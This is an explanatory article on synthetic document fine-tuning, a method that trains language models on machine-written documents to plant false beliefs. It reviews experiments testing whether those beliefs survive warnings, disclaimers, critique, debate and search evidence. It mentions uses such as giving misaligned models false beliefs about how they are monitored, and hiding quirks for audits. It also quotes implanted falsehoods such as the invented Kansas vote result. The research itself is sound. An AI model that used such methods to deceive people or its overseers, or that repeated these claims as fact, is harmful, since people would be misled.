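# How false beliefs implanted by synthetic document fine-tuning hold up or give way under scrutiny

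## How a false belief is implanted and how its survival is measured

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) is a method for changing what a language model states as fact. A developer chooses a claim and has a second model write thousands of articles, papers and web pages that all treat the claim as true. The developer then trains the first model on these documents until it states the claim as fact. In most of the experiments the claim is false, so the training has to override an answer the model already had.

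SDF imitates pretraining, the stage at which the model learned that earlier answer. During pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, much of it from the web. Most of the information the model can later produce about ovens or gravity comes from this stage. Fine-tuning is further, much shorter training of the same network. Developers commonly fine-tune on sample conversations, which helps turn a text predictor into a chat assistant. In SDF, they fine-tune on documents in the same format as the pretraining text.

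The running example is the oven temperature for baking a cake. An ordinary chat model recommends 350°F (177°C), but after SDF the same model recommends 450°F (232°C). The *implanted claim* is 450°F, the *original answer* is 350°F, and *reversion* is the model's return to the original answer under questioning.

### The first full statement of the method

Wang, Griffin and colleagues set out the method in full in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (April 2025), work done mainly at the AI company Anthropic. They proposed using it to build deliberately misaligned models for study, and to replace what a model knows about dangerous subjects with false information. They also proposed giving a misaligned model false beliefs about how its overseers monitor it, or beliefs that would lead it to do something they can detect.

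Many of these uses fail if the change is superficial, so Wang and colleagues needed a way to measure how deep it was. There is no agreed test for belief in a language model, so they adopted a loose working definition, under which a model believes a claim if it behaves consistently with that claim in a wide range of contexts. For each claim, they wrote one description of a world where the claim holds and one of the real world, and generated four tests from the pair. The first is a multiple-choice question with four options, one of which matches the implanted claim. The second asks the model to choose between the implanted claim and the original answer. The third is an open-ended question whose answer is graded by a language model. The fourth, Generative Distinguish, which they regarded as the most stringent, shows the model both descriptions and asks it to reason about which is more likely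 to be true.

They concluded that SDF inserts all but the most implausible beliefs across the model sizes they tried. Even in this first evaluation, though, results on the four tests varied with how strongly the questions challenged the belief. Fine-tuned models leaned towards the implanted claim on the multiple-choice and open-ended questions, but they recovered the truth more often on Generative Distinguish, and this tendency grew as the claims became less plausible.

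*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, October 2025) followed up the April study with a larger set of claims and much harsher questioning. Rowan Wang and Samuel Marks worked on both studies, so the second is not an independent check on the first. The later study found that SDF often, but not always, implants beliefs that hold up.

### From one claim to 40,000 documents

The pipeline starts from a *universe context*, a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the false claim is true. In Slocum and colleagues' context for the cake claim, professional bakers recommend an oven at 450°F, frozen butter, a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract, and olive oil, vinegar and boiling water in the batter. The claim is thus a small cluster of false statements that support one another. A single sentence saying that gravity weakens with the cube of distance would leave open whether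 the year has a different length or some mechanism preserves it. The universe context specifies such details and supplies reasons to accept the claim. One context, about financial traders drawn to prices that follow Fibonacci ratios, includes a named discoverer, an analysis of 14 million trades and a set of brain scans.

A language model then expands the context in stages:

1. It lists types of document in which the claim could turn up, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks.
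2. For each type it drafts specific ideas. For the cake claim, one might be a textbook chapter on oven settings for apprentice pastry cooks.
3. It writes a full document for each idea.
4. It criticises and revises each document.

Wang and colleagues took most of the pipeline from earlier experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues and by Marks and colleagues, but added the last step, revision, themselves. They first reported that revision greatly strengthened the implanted belief. In June 2025 they found that a bug had kept the universe context from the model that wrote the first drafts. Some drafts therefore contradicted that context, and revision was correcting them. After they fixed the bug, the benefit of revision was more modest. Slocum and colleagues still found one round of revision worthwhile and a second round useless or slightly harmful.

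Experiments that started with deliberately poor documents and improved one quality at a time helped explain why consistency matters so much. Making the documents agree with the universe context helped substantially, as did making them state the claim more directly. Making them more realistic helped far less, and it mattered little whether they named famous people and institutions, fictional ones or none. The training appears to work by repeating a coherent story, and who tells the story appears to matter little.

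Each false claim gets 40,000 synthetic documents averaging about 500 tokens, or roughly 20 million tokens in total. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, wrote most of them at a cost of about $80 per claim. Slocum and colleagues added 40,000 ordinary web pages from C4, a public collection of web text, and put a short tag, DOCTAG, in front of every synthetic document. A model trained only on documents about baking cakes at 450°F tends to bring up the subject in conversations that have little to do with it, and both additions are meant to reduce this.

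The tag works through the training objective. Pretraining-style training adjusts the weights to lower the loss

loss = − Σ log p(xₜ | DOCTAG, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the t-th token of the document and p is the probability that the model gives to it. The sum runs over the tokens of the document and leaves out those of the tag; this is what "masking" the tag means. Every prediction about 450°F cakes thus depends on a tag that the model sees but never learns to produce. It takes in the content, and in ordinary chat, where no tag appears, it has less of a push to volunteer it.

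Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Meta's openly available 70-billion-parameter chat model, and normally implanted one claim per training run. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W and learns two thin matrices B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA (up to a scaling factor). The product BA had rank 64. The original weights, including whatever encodes "350°F" as the temperature for baking cakes, stay in place, so the learned update has to outweigh them whenever cakes come up. When it doesn't, the model reverts to its original belief.

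### Four classes of claim

Slocum and colleagues sorted their 24 false claims by how plausible a model would find them before any training. Wang and colleagues had used three classes, and Slocum and colleagues introduced the "subtle" class.

| Class | Number of claims | What the claim conflicts with | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Basic scientific or historical knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
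| Subtle | 5 | World knowledge, but only on inspection | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Before-cutoff | 5 | Reports of recent events in the training data | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 |
| After-cutoff | 5 | Nothing the model has read | The uprising against Syria's Assad government in December 2024 failed |

The cutoff is the date at which the model's training data ends. The model may have read true reports that contradict a false event dated before the cutoff, but it won't have read any that contradict one dated after it.

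The egregious class is broad. It includes the cake claim, which is bad baking advice and surely milder than the claims that the Berlin Wall was a fabrication of Western intelligence and that 2 + 2 gives different results in different places. The researchers based the classes on rules of thumb that they chose because they roughly track how hard a claim is to implant, so some link between class and difficulty is built in. Most classes contain five claims, so one stubborn or fragile claim can noticeably shift a class's average.

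### The models used for comparison

A score for the fine-tuned model means little alone, and Slocum and colleagues set three others beside it.

The *base model* is unaltered Llama. It should recommend 350°F, and its scores show how often the grading finds a false belief where nobody has implanted one. On after-cutoff events, it favors the false version surprisingly often. The researchers picked newsworthy true events, which tend to be unexpected, so a model trained before the fall of the Assad government may well guess that it is still in power. For these events, the effect of the documents therefore has to be measured as the gap between the score after SDF and the base model's score.

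The *prompted model* is the same unaltered Llama with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that presents the false claim as true. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 prompts, as convincing as it could make them, and the researchers kept whichever produced the most belief when the model compared the true and false universe contexts, which favors the prompted model. They found that the selected prompts worked better than pasting in the universe context itself. Because its weights are unchanged, this model still has whatever knowledge of cakes it had before, and its answers show how a model behaves when it is just following an instruction to treat the claim as true.

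The third comparison is *mechanistic editing*, which changes a stored fact by directly altering a localised part of the weights. The researchers used AlphaEdit, a method that treats part of one layer as a table linking subjects to facts. It finds the layer where the old fact seems to be stored and computes a small change that links "the optimal temperature for cake baking" to 450°F instead of 350°F, under a constraint meant to leave other facts unchanged. Since AlphaEdit takes single sentences, they had to split each universe context into separate statements. Short statements lost the context of the story, and long ones blurred the internal signal that the method edits. Edited models did poorly throughout, and in a trial on a smaller Llama, using up to 100 rewordings per statement brought no consistent improvement. Because these models showed little belief in the false facts to begin with,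 a low score under challenge is weak evidence of reversion.

### The implanted belief rate

To score a reply, Slocum and colleagues gave a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, the true and false universe contexts, the question and the reply. The judge decides whether the reply fits the false account, fits the true account or is ambiguous. Ambiguous replies drop out. What remains gives the implanted belief rate:

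implanted belief rate = n_false / (n_false + n_true)

where n_false counts the replies that side with the implanted claim and n_true those that side with the original answer.

Discarding ambiguous replies keeps vague answers from counting as belief in either version, but it also hides some changes and exaggerates others. Suppose a researcher asks a fine-tuned model 100 questions about cakes, first plainly and then under three kinds of pressure. All the numbers are invented.

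| Condition | Sides with 450°F | Sides with 350°F | Ambiguous | Implanted belief rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 80 | 10 | 10 | 80/90 = 0.89 |
| Pressure A | 40 | 5 | 55 | 40/45 = 0.89 |
| Pressure B | 10 | 10 | 80 | 10/20 = 0.50 |
| Pressure C | 45 | 45 | 10 | 45/90 = 0.50 |

Under pressure A, the rate does not change, although the model asserts 450°F half as often as before. Pressures B and C both lower the rate to 0.50. Under C, the model returns to the original answer, 350°F, in 35 more replies. Under B, it gives that answer no more often than before and mostly becomes evasive. Readers therefore need the number of discarded replies, as well as the rate, to tell B from C.

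Refusals raise the same problem. Asked about events after the cutoff, models often reply that they don't know. Slocum and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model did this about 20% of the time and the base model about 50%, and they computed the after-cutoff scores on the open-ended test from the remaining answers only. The two models' scores may therefore be based on different questions. They also leave out the drop in refusals, which is itself an effect of the training.

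The judge's instructions also differ from test to test. On questions about the indirect consequences of a claim, the judge generally counts a reply that never mentions the false details as support for the original answer. On questions that ask the model for rough numerical estimates, the judge counts such a reply as ambiguous. A rate of 0.6 therefore means different things on the two tests, and comparisons are safest within a single test.

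### What counts as reversion

Under questioning, the cake model might revert, saying that bakers use 350°F and that 450°F would burn the outside. It might instead hedge, saying that recipes vary and the best temperature depends on the oven, in which case the judge will probably discard the reply. It might also refuse to answer. Neither a hedge nor a refusal shows which temperature the model would have named. Both show that the implanted claim has less influence on what the model says, but the model has not returned to its original answer.

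Agreement with the user is harder to separate out because it can look exactly like reversion. For example, a user may insist that the right figure is 350°F, and the model may thank them for the correction. Chat models often give way like this even when their original claim was true. The judge for open-ended replies checks which account a reply fits, but it isn't instructed to consider whether the model is only going along with the user, so a concession like this would count toward n_true in the formula. The judge for practical tasks, such as writing software for an oven, does have to make a similar distinction. One way to check whether the model has reverted would be to ask again in a fresh conversation where nobody has mentioned 350°F.

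### The baseline without any challenge

The open-ended questions provide the starting level for every later test. The questioner asks neutrally about the subject of the claim, with no warning or counterargument. Slocum and colleagues found high rates of implanted belief in subtle and before-cutoff claims after SDF on only 10,000 documents, and belief in egregious claims kept rising as they added more. With the full 40,000, models from several families showed close to the maximum rate of belief on a set of six claims, two of them egregious. Although training was only in English, the rates stayed the same when the researchers asked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

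The researchers present most of these results in bar charts, but they state one figure in the text, for the egregious claim that programmers commonly mark code with an "ignore below" comment and that reviewers then skip it. After fine-tuning, 80% of the model's gradable replies supported this claim. When the researchers kept the amount of training fixed but used only 2,000 different documents, repeated many times, the figure fell to 50%. The starting level of belief thus depends on the training recipe as well as the claim.

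A high score on the open-ended questions is also easy to reach. Training only on paraphrases of the universe context, rather than on varied documents, barely changed these scores, although it greatly lowered scores on tests where the model had to apply the claim to something else. When Slocum and colleagues told an unaltered Llama to pretend that the false claim was true, it also scored well on the open-ended questions, and its score dropped only once they told it to scrutinise its own reasoning.

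## Telling the model that its training documents were false

A model that recommends 450°F after SDF may believe the figure, or it may have learned to answer in line with documents that it still represents as false. In the second case, a warning that the documents are false should restore the original answer. Slocum and colleagues tested warnings given in the prompt after training and warnings included in the training documents.

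### The warning prompt

The system prompt contains the warning, and the model then answers the same open-ended questions used for the baseline. The warning begins "You were just finetuned on something false" and includes instructions to answer based on "what you actually believe, not what you were taught" and to rely on common sense and first principles. The judge grades the replies as before.

The warning lowered the implanted belief rate only slightly in SDF models, but by a large amount in the prompted model, which only has the claim in its system prompt. In the study's main robustness tests, SDF did poorly mainly on some of the egregious claims.

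One before-cutoff claim concerns an August 2022 vote in Kansas. Voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights protections from the state constitution, but in the implanted version they approved it by 52% to 48%. With the warning in place, the researchers asked how the vote had gone. The SDF model answered that the amendment had passed, repeated the invented margin and added the six-week abortion ban that supposedly followed. It attributed all this to "verified information". The prompted model answered that voters had defeated the amendment and corrected the false statement in its prompt.

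The warning asks the model for its actual beliefs and appeals to common sense and first principles. If training has changed what the model takes to be true, it can comply with the request for its actual beliefs by repeating the implanted claim. Only the appeal to common sense and first principles can help it reject the claim, and this helps far more with some claims than with others. A model can check an inverse cube law of gravity against the orbits of the planets, but it can't work out the result of a referendum from first principles. Some of the difference in results between egregious claims and invented events may therefore come from the wording of the prompt.

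Slocum and colleagues also varied how much the warning revealed. The mildest version only asked the model to scrutinise its knowledge before answering. A second version added that some of its recent replies had supported a false belief, and the full version also mentioned the fine-tuning. Belief in the SDF models fell slightly as the warnings became more explicit, whereas even the mildest warning substantially lowered the prompted model's rate of belief. Moving the full warning from the system prompt to the user's message made it slightly more effective, again mostly on the prompted model.

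Belief in egregious claims is fragile enough that even a supportive prompt can weaken it. When the researchers gave SDF models the system prompt they had written for the prompted model, belief in subtle and before-cutoff claims rose marginally, but belief in egregious claims fell significantly. Stating an absurd claim bluntly may lead the model to examine it, though the experiment does not establish the reason.

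*Social Priors* (2026), a study of how descriptions of AI users affect a model's trust and cooperation, reuses the full warning word for word. It places the warning before 13 questions that ask the model to estimate population shares, and compares the answers with those given without the warning. A partial retreat from the implanted view shows up as a shift in these estimates, whereas the judge in the open-ended test might discard it as ambiguous.

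### Claims in the prompt and claims in the weights

A prompted model can identify and discount the passage in its prompt that contains the false claim, and an instruction to pretend makes this easier. When Slocum and colleagues told unaltered Llama to pretend, it scored high on plain questions but not on context comparison (the Generative Distinguish test), in which a model weighs the two universe contexts against each other.

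In another test, the researchers described situations in which the false answer would cause harm, so pretending conflicted with the model's training to avoid harm. For subtle and before-cutoff claims, the pretending model then gave answers that matched the implanted claim much less often than the SDF model did. If SDF merely taught a model to pretend, both models should have abandoned the claim to a similar extent.

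Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to close the gap between prompting and SDF by training a single model to accept any fact placed in its prompt, so that researchers would not need a new training run for each one. They generated roughly 10,000 false facts in 31 subject areas and kept 200 to 500 documents on each. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on these documents, each preceded by a tag containing the relevant fact. To evaluate the model, they used the same tag for facts it had never trained on.

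Their score is stricter than the implanted belief rate. A reply counts only if the model acts on the fact and never cites the tag or the prompt as its source, in either its answer or its reasoning. On simple questions, the unaltered model scored 0.09. Training on 100 facts raised the score to 0.65, and training on 10,000 raised it to 0.86. When the unaltered model went along with a fact in its prompt, it almost always mentioned where the fact came from, so those replies did not count. A model that keeps track of the source can easily drop the fact when warned.

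Sutradhar and Roger compared this model with 25 ordinary SDF models, each trained on 10,000 documents about one fact. The model came close to the SDF models on questions about a fact's consequences and on rough numerical estimates, except for events after the cutoff. It did worse when questions assumed the true account, and when a user asked whether it was sure and then cited authoritative sources against it.

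The two researchers then added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for using the fact without naming its source. The model resisted the user's objections better than before, but still not as well as a model trained with SDF. They caution that this reward closely resembles their measure of belief, which makes the later scores harder to trust.

A model can thus learn to stop citing its prompt and still abandon the claim more easily than a model that learned it from thousands of documents. The visible source explains part of why the prompted model abandons the claim more easily, but probably not all of it. The main results come from one small model, and the same generator produced the training and test facts, so the comparison may differ for other models or facts.

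### Asking the model to name the false claim

The warning prompt comes just before a question about the implanted subject, which gives the model a strong hint about what is false. Slocum and colleagues removed this hint by telling models that their recent fine-tuning had included false information and asking them to identify it. They then counted how often the replies gave specific details of the implanted claim.

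Models struggled to identify the false belief in a single reply. One had been trained to believe that an advisory committee of the US drug regulator unanimously backed Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. It replied mostly in generalities, suggesting that errors were common in emerging medical research and technical specifications. It mentioned the committee's recommendation on Relyvrio as an example of something open to interpretation, but did not suggest that the unanimous vote was false.

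Models were better at identifying the implanted claim over four turns of conversation with a second model. The second model did not know the claim either and was told only to help the first work out what it might be.

A model that names its own implanted claim might seem to have detected a falsehood. To check, the researchers repeated the test but told the models that the recent fine-tuning had included *true* information. The models mentioned the implanted claim about as often as before:

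P(mention | told "false") ≈ P(mention | told "true")

If the models had learned that the claim was false, they should mention it clearly more often when asked for something false than when asked for something true. Roughly equal rates suggest that the models mention whatever recent training has made prominent, whichever of the two the question asks for.

Changes to the training recipe support the same conclusion. Models trained on the synthetic documents alone could name some of the implanted claims. Mixing in ordinary web pages made this less common, and adding the masked tag almost eliminated it. Both measures make the subject less prominent, and neither strongly affected belief in the claim. If the models had been recognising a falsehood, it is hard to see why making the subject less prominent would have stopped them. However, the comparison between "true" and "false" is less informative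 for the full recipe, because both rates are near zero and would look similar whatever the cause.

Slocum and colleagues asked models whether they had any surprising or unconventional beliefs, and the models often answered with the implanted claim. The researchers traced this to the wording of the training data. For six of the claims, they counted words such as "surprising", "overlooked", "little-known" and "unprecedented", and found them much more often in the synthetic documents than in ordinary web text. A model trained on many documents about a surprising discovery in baking learns to associate the false temperature with being surprising, so a question about surprising beliefs brings it up. The documents present the claim as both surprising and true, so giving this answer doesn't amount to admitting that the claim is false.

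The flaw matters because researchers use SDF to prepare models for auditing exercises, in which one team trains a hidden quirk into a model and another tries to find it. A standard question could reveal the quirk and make the auditors' methods look better than they are. Slocum and colleagues therefore recommend checking for such tricks and keeping the document writer from describing the claim as surprising.

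### Knowledge of the method

Future models may well know about SDF from pretraining, since descriptions of the method are on the web. Such a model might become suspicious when it is trained on thousands of articles that give an odd oven temperature. Slocum and colleagues tested this possibility using the April 2025 blog post in which Wang and colleagues described the method. Slocum and colleagues first removed the post's references to claims in their own test set.

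In one experiment, they trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of the post and then applied SDF as usual, to imitate a model whose training data described the technique before anyone used it. In the other, they placed the post in the system prompt of models that had already been through SDF. This is less realistic, but the model has the explanation in its context while it answers. Neither treatment lowered belief in the implanted claims, either on direct questions or on the harder context comparison.

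These results show only that general knowledge of SDF did not protect the models. The post describes the procedure but doesn't identify the cake temperature, or any of the model's other beliefs, as a product of it. A harder test would combine the post with the warning prompt, so that the model had a full account of the method and was also told that someone had used it on that model.

### Disclaimers inside the training documents

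A warning in the training documents reaches the model before the belief has formed. Slocum and colleagues tried two kinds of disclaimer at the top of every synthetic document. In the generic version, they stated that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In the claim-specific version, they also summarized the universe context and identified its false parts. With this version, a cake article recommending 450°F would begin with a notice that the temperature was wrong.

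Both disclaimers reduced belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on subtle and before-cutoff claims. A more eye-catching label, which presented each document as a fake from "Makebelievistan", did no better outside the egregious class.

When the researchers asked the models directly whether such documents were trustworthy, the models easily picked out the disclaimer and recognised that the documents were false. Slocum and colleagues see two possible explanations. Models may not use this ability during training, or they may recognise that a document is false and absorb its content anyway.

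The training objective makes the second possibility less surprising. The loss depends only on how well the model predicts the next token, not on whether it endorses the text, and the tokens after the disclaimer still describe cakes baking at 450°F. To protect the original answer, the disclaimer would have to lead the model to store the content as something found only in false documents, which apparently doesn't happen for plausible claims.

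The researchers also tested disclaimers in chats, because models might be more critical of what they read in a conversation. They had already found that invented conversations between a user and an assistant implant claims about as well as documents do, as long as the model trains on both the user's and the assistant's messages. They then added a disclaimer to the start of either the user's message or the assistant's reply. Both versions weakened belief in egregious claims, slightly more so when the disclaimer was in the user's message, but neither affected belief in more plausible ones.

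If this holds for ordinary training data, a fact-checker's note at the top of a false article may do little to stop a model from learning the falsehood. But the experiments used tens of thousands of documents on a single claim, and an isolated article would have far less influence even without the note.

### Documents that look synthetic

Explicit labels have little effect on plausible claims, and subtler signs of forgery probably matter little too. Slocum and colleagues asked unaltered Llama to rate synthetic documents on a scale from 1 (written by a human) to 10 (written by a machine). For most of the claims they checked, Llama rated the documents as highly synthetic, often nearly as much so as documents with an explicit warning. It still adopted the claims when trained on the documents.

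Training also changed these ratings, so a fine-tuned model's ratings of its own training data are unreliable. After SDF, a model rated the documents about its own implanted claim as more realistic than unaltered Llama did. For the Kansas and Relyvrio claims, the fine-tuned model even rated them as more realistic than a sample of real web pages.

The pipeline's revision step supports the same conclusion. It is partly meant to remove obvious traces of machine writing, such as a placeholder where a name should be. Revision strengthened the implanted beliefs, even though Claude Sonnet 4 rated the revised documents as *more* synthetic than the drafts. Revision therefore does not seem to work by making the documents more convincing as human writing.

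The experiments on document quality, in which consistency and directness mattered more than realism, used the warning prompt as well as plain questions. Naming famous people and institutions made little difference, although earlier research had suggested that models learn during training to give more weight to sources that look reliable.

Technical language was a partial exception. When the researchers had Claude replace it with everyday language, belief fell on some tests, particularly context comparison. That test uses highly technical descriptions, so a model trained on simpler documents may do worse on it for reasons unrelated to authority. The rewriting also made many documents more generic, and the researchers could not tell which change caused the drop.

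Synthetic documents also worked better than plain explanatory text that stated the claim directly, without the framing of an article or report, even at the same total number of tokens. Because realism had only a weak effect, the variety of situations in the documents may explain this better than their credibility.

### Training the model to pretend

One kind of warning did prevent implantation. Slocum and colleagues trained models on chats whose system prompt gave the false universe context, labelled it false and instructed the assistant to pretend it was true. The assistant's replies treated the claim as fact. When the researchers removed the system prompt and asked their usual evaluation questions, the models did not side with the false claim in any of the three classes tested: egregious, subtle and before-cutoff.

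An instruction to pretend was less effective in documents. It completely prevented egregious claims from being implanted and substantially lowered context comparison scores, but some belief in the more plausible claims remained.

| Warning during training | Format | Prompt or preamble gives the false account | Instruction to pretend | Plausible claims still implanted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic disclaimer | Documents | No | No | Yes |
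| Claim-specific disclaimer | Documents | Yes, in summary | No | Yes |
| Disclaimer in a message | Chats | No | No | Yes |
| Pretend instruction | Documents | Yes, in summary | Yes | Partly |
| Pretend instruction | Chats | Yes | Yes | No |

The claim-specific disclaimer and the instruction to pretend, when placed in documents, both come with a summary of the false account. They differ mainly in the request to pretend, so the request itself seems to have an effect. Moving it from documents to chats strengthens that effect.

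Slocum and colleagues think role-play likely explains this, though they do not claim to have demonstrated it. Chat models can already speak in character, and an instruction to pretend puts the model in character before it sees the false replies. Training would then mainly change the parts of the network that handle role-play and have little effect on the parts that produce sincere answers. Once the instruction is gone, the model would return to its normal character, which has not learned the claim.

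A simpler explanation is that the chats left the model with little to learn. In these chats, the loss is

loss = − Σ log p(yₜ | s, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the t-th token of the conversation and s is the system prompt. The gradient, which determines how much the weights change, shrinks as the model's probability for the correct token approaches 1. Here s contains the whole false story and a request to go along with it, and unaltered Llama complies with such requests readily. It can therefore predict much of the assistant's side without storing anything new about cakes. The claim-specific disclaimer also supplies the story in advance, yet plausible claims still took hold, which counts against this explanation. But a summary gives away less of a 500-token article than a full prompt gives away of a short reply.

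Further experiments could separate the two explanations by using chats that supply the false account without asking the model to pretend, which the table does not include. If these chats also failed to implant the claim, the instruction to pretend would not be needed to explain the failure, which would support the simpler explanation. If they succeeded, role-play would look more likely.

In a second experiment, researchers could ask a model trained on the pretend chats to play a baker in an invented world, with a prompt that mentions no temperature. If training had stored the claim in the model's role-play behaviour, the baker should recommend 450°F more often than one played by unaltered Llama. Researchers could also record the loss and the size of the weight changes during training, both of which should be small if the simpler explanation is right.

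The answer affects how well SDF is likely to work on more capable models. If the role-play account is right, a model that recognised the documents as synthetic and treated them as fiction might keep its original answers without any instruction from a developer. If the simpler account is right, recognition alone would give little protection, because without the false story in its prompt, the model would still have to learn the story to predict the documents.

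## Asking the model to find the error, and arguing with it

A warning tells the model that something it learned is false, but not what. Slocum and colleagues also tried more specific challenges. They asked the model what was wrong with the implanted claim, had a second model argue against the claim, and let the first model come across evidence that contradicted it.

### Finding the false statement in a text

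In the critique test, the researchers ask one of the usual open-ended questions and collect a reply that agrees with the implanted claim. They then tell the model that the reply reflects some false beliefs, and ask it to identify exactly what is false and answer the original question again.

SDF models usually missed the falsehood, except in the least plausible claims. Asking for a critique substantially reduced belief in egregious claims and had a weaker effect on other classes of claim.

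In a transcript about the Kansas vote, the SDF model missed the error. The text it was criticizing contained the invented result and a claim that this result had triggered a six-week abortion ban that courts had previously blocked. The model objected to the sentence about the ban, then conceded that the sentence was right, and finally said it was unclear whether the ban remained blocked. Its final answer was that the amendment had passed. The prompted model immediately objected to the result, saying that 59% of voters had rejected the amendment and giving its real name, "Value Them Both". Neither detail was in the text, so the model probably drew on its pretraining.

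The SDF model's muddled objection is roughly what one would expect from a model that accepts the whole story but has to find fault with part of it.

Slocum and colleagues ran the test in two versions, telling the model either that it had written the text itself or that another model had. Attributing the text to another model exposed the falsehood somewhat better in some cases. This may be because chat models tend to stand by their own earlier replies, though the experiment does not test this explanation.

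A successful critique does not prove that the model disbelieved the claim beforehand, because the announcement that the text contains an error is itself evidence. Suppose the text makes five independent statements, the model knows that exactly one is false, and it gives statement i a probability qᵢ of being false. Then

P(statement i is the false one) = oᵢ / (o₁ + … + o₅), where oᵢ = qᵢ / (1 − qᵢ)

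Suppose a model assigns the implanted claim a 20% chance of being false and each of the other four statements a 2% chance. The odds of being false are then 0.25 for the claim and about 0.02 for each of the others. If the model is told that one of the five is false, it should name the implanted claim with a probability of about 0.75, even though it initially gave that claim an 80% chance of being true. So a model can find the falsehood because it assigns that statement a slightly higher chance of being false than the others. In the Kansas text, the result and its surrounding details all came from the same synthetic documents, so the SDF model may have assigned each an equally low chance of being false.

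### The inverse cube law

Gravity provides the clearest case of a model that gives different answers under different questioning. Slocum and colleagues found that a model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but picked it out as false when they asked for a critique of a text that stated it. The two laws are

original answer: F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

implanted claim: F = Gm₁m₂ / r³

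where F is the force between two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r, and G is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter under the original law and to an eighth under the implanted one. A typical exercise gives the masses and the distance and asks for the force. To answer it, the model needs a formula, and training has made the inverse cube the formula that comes to mind. The exercise gives it no reason to compare the formula with anything else it knows.

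A critique gives the model a reason to compare the false law with other facts it learned, and for gravity there are many. For a planet on a circular orbit, the square of the orbital period grows with the cube of the distance from the Sun under the inverse square law, but would grow with the fourth power under an inverse cube law. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year should last √(5.2³) ≈ 11.9 Earth years under the first law and √(5.2⁴) ≈ 27 under the second. The real figure is 11.9, which will have appeared many times in the model's pretraining data.

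It is unknown whether the model made any such check, because Slocum and colleagues print critique transcripts only for Kansas. The model may instead have recalled the textbook formula. Either way, the original answer must still have been available after training. This fits the LoRA setup, which leaves the original weights in place and adds an update to them. For gravity, the update seems strong enough to determine the answer to an exercise but too weak to survive a direct request to look for mistakes. A model can therefore score high on plain questions and still retain a competing answer that a different question would bring out.

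### Two complete accounts side by side

In the context comparison test, the model reads the full true and false universe contexts, reasons about them and chooses the one it considers correct. Neither SDF models nor prompted models showed much belief in egregious claims on this test.

The presence of the original answer does not seem to explain, on its own, why the test is hard for an implanted belief. Two-option multiple-choice questions also show the model both answers, and Slocum and colleagues found that scores on them were similar to those on open-ended questions. A model that has learned to bake at 450°F can thus be shown "350°F" as an option and still choose 450°F.

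The full accounts add detail, and the researchers ask the model to reason before it chooses. The false account of cake baking includes vinegar and other unusual ingredients, each of which gives the model another chance to notice an error. An invented referendum result gives it fewer chances because its details are ordinary for a referendum.

The comparison also favors the implanted claim. The pipeline generated every training document from the false account, so an SDF model has been trained on that account's contents thousands of times in one form or another. The contents of the true account appeared only in scattered places during pretraining. Models trained only on paraphrases of the false account did about as well on context comparison as models trained on varied documents, so familiarity with the text may explain part of a high score. Egregious claims fail despite this advantage, which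 makes their failure more telling.

### Debating another model

For the debate test, Slocum and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 to point out contradictions that follow from the implanted claim and to convince the other model, over a four-turn conversation, that the claim is false. SDF models kept most of their implanted beliefs, except, again, for some of the egregious claims, while prompted models often abandoned theirs. The SDF models often argued back, citing details from the universe context to try to convince Claude that it was wrong.

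In the Kansas debate, Claude argued that a margin of 52% to 48% was too narrow to have such immediate legal consequences. The SDF model replied that unexpectedly high turnout in rural western and southern counties had offset opposition in suburban areas such as Camden County, although Kansas has no county by that name. It said the ban came quickly because supporters had prepared a legal strategy in advance, and it attributed Claude's doubts to continuing court challenges. It still held that the amendment had passed after Claude challenged it three more times.

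Claude's case was weak, however. The narrow four-point margin does not contradict the amendment's legal effect, because the amendment still won. Claude never said that voters had rejected the amendment, and two of its three challenges broke off in mid-sentence. The SDF model only had to defend a coherent story against the objection that it was surprising. One transcript can't show how typical this was, but the problem probably affects invented events more than egregious claims. Claude could cite the length of Jupiter's year to challenge an inverse cube law, but it has little evidence against a made-up referendum result except the real result. Some of the difference between the classes may therefore come from the evidence available to the challenger.

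The prompted model gradually made concessions when challenged in a similar way. In its last reply, it apologised, agreed that its narrative was "indeed problematic" and referred to the amendment's "supposed victory", but it never said that the amendment had been defeated. The researchers describe this as acknowledging inconsistencies without entirely abandoning the fact. The judge might well discard such a reply as ambiguous.

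The SDF model was just as polite. It called one of Claude's observations "particularly astute" and praised its "meticulous analysis", while repeating that voters had approved the amendment. Readers of these transcripts therefore need to look at what a model asserts about the claim, not how agreeable it sounds.

### Contradictions and distractions

In a related test, Slocum and colleagues confronted the model with true facts that conflict with the implanted claim. For the cake claim, a questioner might point out that cake mix packets list a baking temperature of 350°F. SDF models did not abandon their beliefs. They often replied that the matter required a "nuanced understanding", which is vague enough to allow both statements.

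Replies of this kind are hard to score. A reply that packet instructions are for beginners defends the claim, but a reply that the best temperature depends on many factors may just be evasive, and the judge may discard it as ambiguous.

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether distracting the model would weaken its implanted beliefs. People trying to get round a chat model's safety training sometimes surround a forbidden question with unrelated, provocative ones, which can suppress behaviour that fine-tuning has changed only superficially. If SDF had merely taught the model to produce "450°F" in response to the word "cake", similar distractions might disrupt that response. The researchers added 2, 3, 5 or 10 distracting clauses to their questions, and belief in the implanted claims did not fall.

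### Contrary evidence met in context

The most effective challenge presented the truth as a web search result, without any argument. Slocum and colleagues placed the model in a fictional setting where it could use tools, asked it an open-ended question, and supplied the start of a reply in which it had already run a search. The search returned the complete true universe context, and belief in the implanted claims fell substantially.

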